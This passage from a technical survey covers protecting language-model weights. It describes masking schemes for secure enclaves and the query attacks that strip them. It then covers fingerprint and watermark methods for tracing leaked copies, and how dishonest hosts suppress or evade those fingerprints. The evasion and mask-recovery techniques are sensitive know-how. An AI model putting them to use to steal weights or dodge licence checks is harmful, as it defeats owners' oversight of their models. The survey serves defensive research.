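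- He submits (1, 0, 0). This time the enclave adds three times its stored vector, which gives (7, 3, 9), and he gets back (3, 7, 9). This would be a multiple of (1, 2, 3) if the second number were 6, so the 1 must have moved to the second position.

Repeating this for every position reveals the whole permutation and therefore the order of the weights. For a real layer with ten stored vectors, the attacker needs slightly more than ten queries to learn the masks, then one query per input. The attack doesn't require a public base model, but the attacker must choose the values entering the enclave, which makes him more active than the attackers in the tests of ArrowMatch and Collapse.

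The attack took about six minutes for one layer of LLaMA-3-8B, so all 32 layers would take a little over three hours at that rate. Saini and colleagues ran most of their attacks on simulations of the protocols, so the result applies to TransLinkGuard-like systems that take this shortcut. Storing more vectors only increases the number of queries the attacker needs, and a 128 MB enclave has room for at most about 56 vectors per layer.

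The same weakness affects the checks that Soter and TSQP use to catch a dishonest graphics chip. The enclave mixes test inputs with known answers into the real inputs. It makes these tests by combining a few stored inputs, so an attacker can learn to recognise the tests, answer them correctly and falsify everything else. This also matters for confidentiality, because a security argument that assumes the user follows the protocol needs a way to make him do so.

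An enclave could avoid reusing masks by preparing fresh ones while the device is idle. This would speed up answers without reducing the enclave's total work. On the server that Saini and colleagues used, preparing enough masks for a 128-token prompt would take about three minutes.

### Amulet leaves the masks on

Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Amulet*, avoid unmasking the result after every layer. The enclave multiplies each weight matrix by dense random matrices on both sides, choosing them so that neighbouring masks cancel:

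(PXQ₀) × (Q₀⁻¹WQ₁) = P(XW)Q₁

The left side is the masked input times the masked weights, and the right side is the correct result under a new mask. The next layer's weights start with Q₁⁻¹, so the calculation can continue on the graphics chip. The enclave only has to mask the first input and unmask the final answer, however many layers the model has.

Functions such as ReLU are harder because their output depends on whether each number is negative, and dense mixing destroys that information. Before ReLU, Amulet therefore replaces the dense mask with a random shuffle and multiplies the values by random positive numbers. It then restores the dense mask after ReLU. All of this runs on the graphics chip, using matrices the enclave prepared earlier.

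Amulet ran 2.8 to 4.8 times slower than an unprotected model on the same laptop, but 8 to 9 times faster than a model run entirely inside the enclave. The protected files were up to three times as large as the originals. The enclave must also prepare new masks for every inference, which took 0.72 seconds for the smallest version of GPT-2. Mao and colleagues count this time as preprocessing, separate from the delay the user experiences.

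The paper claims to guarantee that what the user sees carries no information about any layer's weights, however much computing power he has. Its proof treats the masks as uniformly random and independent, and rests on the argument that any original matrix could have produced the masked one.

The guarantee can't hold as stated, because Amulet's formulas reveal some information. Multiplying a value by a positive number doesn't change its sign, so the user can count how many values entering each ReLU are negative. By changing the input gradually, the user can see when a unit switches on or off and in which layer, though not which unit. Carlini and colleagues had to infer such switching points from a model's outputs.

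The attention layers of a language model also leak information. Amulet masks two of their matrices, V and O, as N⁻¹VS and S⁻¹ON. Multiplying the masked matrices cancels S and gives N⁻¹(VO)N. The diagonal entries of this product have the same sum as those of VO, so the user learns an exact fact about the secret weights. A public base model would also give approximate values for VO, which would yield approximate equations for N. It is an open question whether fine-tuned weights stay close enough to the base model for an attacker to solve these equations.

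A model's owner shouldn't rely on Amulet's claim of perfect secrecy, but neither leak proves that an attacker can steal the model. Amulet may still be much harder to attack than the masks that take little computation. The result of Zhou and colleagues also doesn't apply to it, because its masks are dense and the enclave never removes them between layers.

### Masks that only look random

*SLIM* (Wang, Guan and colleagues) describes existing schemes as either secure but slow or fast but insecure. The attacks suggest that this is because the enclave needs some structure in the mask, such as a low rank or a small set of stored vectors, to remove it quickly, and the attackers used that same structure to remove it themselves. Schemes that avoid this weakness leave more work to the enclave or, like Amulet, to the graphics chip.

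Some efficient masks may be secure despite these failures. A mask only has to look random to anyone without the key, while the key makes multiplication fast. *Sublinear-Overhead Secure Linear Algebra on a Dishonest Server* (Braverman and Newman, 2025) constructs such masks for customers who rent computing power and want to keep their data private. An enclave could use them to hide both the weights and the inputs. The masks' security depends on a version of Learning Parity with Noise, one of the assumptions behind iO.

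The mask in Braverman and Newman's basic method is the sum of a low-rank matrix and a sparse one, the same form that Collapse defeats. The masks in Collapse's BERT tests had rank 2, but Braverman and Newman let the rank grow in proportion to the size of the matrix and add a far larger number of sparse errors.

Suppose the mask for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has a low-rank part of rank 400 and a sparse part that changes a fifth of the entries. The simplest attack picks 400 entries of a column and succeeds only if the sparse part changed none of them, which has a probability of 0.8^400, or about 2^−129. By a rough calculation, removing the mask takes 6.6 million multiplications per text token, compared with 16.8 million for multiplying by the full matrix, so the enclave still does about 40% of the original work. Resisting better attacks would require a mask that takes more computation to remove.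 For a matrix four times as wide and four times as high, suitable settings reduce the enclave's share to about 20%.

Braverman and Newman reduce the enclave's work further by handing part of the mask removal back to the untrusted machine under additional masks. For large enough matrices, the enclave's share becomes very small. The 2026 paper *Optimal Marginal Mixing for Transvection-Based Trapdoored Matrices over Large Fields* studies a simpler construction that is fast to multiply by in both directions, but the construction's security is still a conjecture.

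## Tracing copies with fingerprints and watermarks

An owner who finds prevention too weak or too slow can hand over readable weights and try to recognise the model if someone misuses it. The model then runs at full speed on any hardware, and customers can adapt it. But the owner can act only after the misuse has happened.

*Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Nasery, Contente et al., 2025) mentions two cases from 2024. The developers of Llama3-V withdrew it after outsiders showed from its answers that it came from another team's model, which the developers had not credited. In the other case, an anonymous user published miqu-1-70b, a private model that its developer had shared with early-access customers. To find out which customer leaked a model, an owner needs a different mark in each copy.

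A model's owner can fingerprint it by training it to give an unusual answer to a secret question. If the owner later suspects that a service is running a copy, they can ask it the question and check for that answer.

### How OML 1.0 checks on hosts

OML 1.0, the version of OML that Cheng and colleagues consider ready for use, relies on fingerprints. It is meant for hosts, which are companies that run the model and offer it to the public as a service.

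1. The owner trains a set of secret questions and answers into the model.
2. A host signs a licence, pays a deposit and receives the weights.
3. For every question from a customer, the host asks a central platform for permission. The platform returns a signed token and records the use, so that the owner can charge for it.
4. Checkers pose as customers and ask the host the secret questions.
5. If an answer matches the secret one, the platform looks for a record of permission. If there is none, the host loses its deposit.

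Here the token is only a receipt. It doesn't block use beforehand, and the model works just as well without it.

The scheme also has to protect honest hosts. The platform tells checkers the secret questions but not the answers, so a dishonest checker can't invent a match. An owner might claim someone else's model by presenting one of its ordinary answers as a fingerprint. A scheme called Chain & Hash makes this difficult by choosing the answers with a cryptographic hash, so the owner can't pick them afterwards to fit a model.

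### The chance of getting caught

Suppose a host leaves a fraction α of its queries unauthorised, and checkers ask n secret questions at times the host cannot predict. Each question falls among the authorised queries with probability 1 − α, so the host escapes all n checks with probability (1 − α)^n.

With 1,000 checks, a host that leaves 1% of its queries unauthorised escapes with probability 0.99^1000, or about one in 23,000. At 0.1%, the probability is 0.999^1000, or 37%. (An appendix to the OML paper calls 1 − α^n the probability of escaping. There, α is the authorised share, and the expression is actually the probability of getting caught.)

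A host with a 37% chance of escaping detection is cheating too rarely to save much. If its fees would come to $10,000, leaving out 0.1% of queries saves $10 and carries a 63% risk of losing the deposit. A host that authorises no queries saves the full $10,000, but the first check catches it. A deposit slightly larger than the total fees therefore makes cheating unprofitable on average, whatever fraction the host leaves out.

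The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- The checks are independent. A host that cheats only on one large customer's queries is safe if no checker can pose as that customer.
- Outsiders can query the service. Nobody can check a hospital that runs the model only for its own staff, or a person who uses it at home.
- The host can't recognise the secret questions. If it can, it may simply buy tokens for those questions and answer all the others without permission.

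OML 1.0 can therefore discourage a business from selling unlicensed access, but it does not deter private use. Users also lose some privacy because the platform has to register every query.

Each check uses up a fingerprint, since the host sees the question and can block it in future. *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (Nasery, Hayase and colleagues, 2025) advises owners to assume that a fingerprint becomes public after a single test. A thousand checks then require at least a thousand fingerprints. *Training AI to be Loyal* (Oh, Tyagi and Viswanath, 2025) limits each licence to a fixed period or a fixed number of answers, so the supply of fingerprints only has to last until the licence ends.

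### How many fingerprints a model can hold

Random strings of text make convenient secret questions because training the model on them hardly affects its other answers, but a host can easily spot them. Natural questions are harder to spot, but training the model to give them arbitrary answers damages what it has already learned. Cheng and colleagues reduced the damage by repeatedly averaging the model's weights with the original ones during training. This let them put 1,024 natural-looking fingerprints into Mistral-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, while keeping its accuracy close to the original model's.

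Nasery, Hayase and colleagues fit far more fingerprints into a model by choosing answers that are unusual but still sensible. Suppose the question is when to visit Kyoto, and the model's most likely first words are "spring" (60%), "autumn" (25%), "winter" (6%), "May" (4%) and "summer" (2%). The method skips the most likely words until their probabilities total at least 80%, which removes "spring" and "autumn", and picks one of the next three at random. The model already gives that answer some probability, so learning it requires only a small change. With this method, called Perinucleus sampling, they put 24,576 fingerprints into Llama-3.1-8B without a significant loss of performance. With natural questions and random answers, performance dropped noticeably beyond 256 fingerprints.

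Hosts often fine-tune a model, which can erase fingerprints by accident. Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned their marked models on Alpaca, a public set of about 50,000 instructions with answers. In the model with 64 fingerprints, 63 survived, but only 712 survived of 1,024, and 1,171 of 8,192. With 712 working fingerprints, a host that leaves 1% of its queries unauthorised escapes detection with a probability of about one in 1,300. Perinucleus fingerprints lasted better on the same data, with 77% of 1,024 and over 60% of 8,192 surviving. Only 9% of 1,024 fingerprints survived when their answers were random words.

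Even a host's standing instructions to the model can keep a fingerprint from appearing. In a version of Mistral-7B trained to follow instructions, an average of 47% of the secret answers appeared under ten such instructions, and only 5% appeared when the model had to reply like Shakespeare. Cheng and colleagues raised the average to 98% by including 20 other instructions in the fingerprint training. That model's accuracy did not fall, but the basic version's fell from 55% to 46%, or to 50% with stronger precautions.

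### False matches and colluding hosts

A single matching answer is weak evidence that a model is a copy. If the owner picks each Perinucleus answer from three candidates, a different model could match up to a third of them by chance. If the owner claims a model only when more than 60 of 100 answers match, the bound given by Nasery, Hayase and colleagues puts the probability of a false claim below one in a million. Under OML 1.0, by contrast, a host loses its deposit after one unauthorised match, so a host honestly using another model could lose its money by coincidence unless the secret answers were much longer or rarer.

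Giving each host different fingerprints shows who leaked a copy, but it also helps hosts that work together avoid detection, because they can put every question to all their copies and refuse to answer when the replies differ. Nasery, Hayase and colleagues counter this by putting each fingerprint into a random selection of copies. In one test they made 2,048 copies, and each fingerprint had a 24.3% chance of being put into any given copy.

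With 2,048 fingerprints, any three colluding hosts have about 29 in common. Their copies give the same answers to these questions, so the hosts can't find the shared fingerprints by comparing answers. Each secret answer adds one point to the score of every copy that contains that fingerprint. If the colluders suppress every fingerprint they don't all share, each of their copies scores about 29 points, and an innocent copy scores about seven. In tests with more than 2,048 fingerprints, this method identified a colluder almost every time. Tracing larger groups requires far more fingerprints, but those groups also have to run more copies for every question.

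### Hosts that try to escape detection

Fine-tuning on Alpaca represents the changes a host might make to a model for ordinary reasons. Nasery, Contente and colleagues instead tested ten fingerprinting schemes against a host that wants to avoid detection. This attacker has the weights and knows how the scheme works, but doesn't know the secret questions and has no other model of equal quality. Four of the five researchers also worked on OML, so most of them have an interest in fingerprints working.

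The best attacks defeated every fingerprint in eight schemes, including Perinucleus. They defeated 94% in the ninth and 65% in the tenth, so the abstract's claim that they bypassed all ten completely is wrong. The attacked models usually kept more than 90% of their performance on four standard tests, and often more than 95%. The experiments covered models with roughly 1 to 8 billion parameters and used 16 or 128 fingerprints. Adding more fingerprints would not help much if the same attack works on nearly all of them.

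Memorisation is the main weakness, because a model trained to repeat a secret answer becomes unusually certain of it, and a host that controls the model can detect this certainty and change the reply. With less training, the answer would be less conspicuous but easier to erase through ordinary fine-tuning. Some other schemes use computer-optimised questions that look like gibberish, so a host can refuse to answer them.

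In the most resistant scheme, the owner trains the model to favour certain secret word pairs when it discusses one subject, such as health, instead of giving fixed answers. The owner later tests whether the pairs appear too often to be a coincidence. Before the attack, the typical probability of such an excess arising by chance was about 10^−11 per reply. Afterwards it was about 0.05, which is weak evidence from one reply but could become convincing over many. However, a host that worked out the subject could make the model refuse to discuss it.

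*Inhibitory Attacks on Backdoor-based Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (Fu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) considers a host that has comparable models and combines their answers. With three models, one method suppressed every fingerprint from three older schemes, and the combination did at least as well on standard tests as the best of the three alone. Randomly sharing fingerprints between copies doesn't prevent this attack, because the other models come from different owners. But the host has to run three models instead of one, and someone who steals a model far better than any other has no comparable models to combine it with.

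Fu and colleagues also compared ways of removing fingerprints by changing the weights. Ordinary fine-tuning removed none of them. Merging the model with an unmarked one removed them in one case at one ratio, but failed at others. MEraser, which fine-tunes in two stages, removed 90% to 100%, but needed different settings for each scheme. This casts doubt on Oh and colleagues' claim that removing every fingerprint by fine-tuning would badly damage a model, though Fu and colleagues did not test Perinucleus.

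To help fingerprints survive fine-tuning, Oh and colleagues propose imitating an attacker's fine-tuning while inserting them, so that the model learns to keep them. They expect this to work better than similar attempts to protect a model's safety training, because the attacker doesn't know which answers to erase. *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) reports that its fingerprints survive almost perfectly after fine-tuning on Alpaca and a set of medical conversations, and that they also survive when the weights are stored with fewer digits. But ordinary fine-tuning is an easy test, since the older schemes also passed it in Fu and colleagues' experiments.

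*AdaptPrint* (2026) is more relevant to filtering because it needs few resources to generate new questions suited to each service, so a host can't rely on blocking a fixed list. *Construction-Driven Injection* (2026) tries to make trained-in fingerprints harder to notice, but acknowledges that inserting them always makes the model somewhat less useful.

Nasery, Contente and colleagues recommend fingerprints that use natural questions, have answers that do not stand out in the model's probabilities, can be checked without an exact match, and reveal nothing about one another. These aims are sensible, but a scheme that meets them would still need testing against attackers who know its design.

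### Marks that nobody can remove

Theorists call a hidden mark in a program a watermark. Whether a watermark can be made impossible to remove without breaking the program depends on whether the mark changes what the program does.

An owner can record a customer's number in the order of a layer's hidden units without changing the model's answers. A layer of 1,000 units has more than enough orders to give every person on Earth a different one. But a customer can erase the fingerprint by sorting the units by their first weight, because every customer who does so ends up with the same file.

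Barak and colleagues proved that if indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) exists, a user can remove any mark that leaves the program's function exactly unchanged. The user applies iO to the marked copy, and no efficient test can distinguish the result from the unmarked program padded to the same size and obfuscated in the same way. An efficient detector that finds no mark in unmarked programs will therefore almost certainly find none in the user's copy, which still works perfectly. This isn't yet a practical attack, but it rules out a proof that such marks are permanent unless iO is impossible.

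This argument does not apply to fingerprints, because they change a few answers and so the marked and unmarked programs are no longer equivalent. In *Watermarking Cryptographic Capabilities* (2016), Cohen and colleagues used this exception to build watermarks that attackers provably cannot remove. Their construction, which itself relies on iO, marks a pseudorandom function by changing its answers on such a small share of inputs that users would almost never notice. An efficient attacker cannot target these inputs because they look like all the others, and removing the mark would leave him with a program that is wrong on nearly all inputs.

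This guarantee lets the owner recognise a program but doesn't stop the user from copying and running it. It covers only certain cryptographic functions that nobody can learn from their outputs, such as pseudorandom functions, decryption and signing. A user can train a surrogate on an ordinary model's answers, and the surrogate is unlikely to learn the secret replies if the user never asks the secret questions. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this threat to OML 1.0 and say that fingerprints designed to survive such copying are not yet mature enough for models that generate text.
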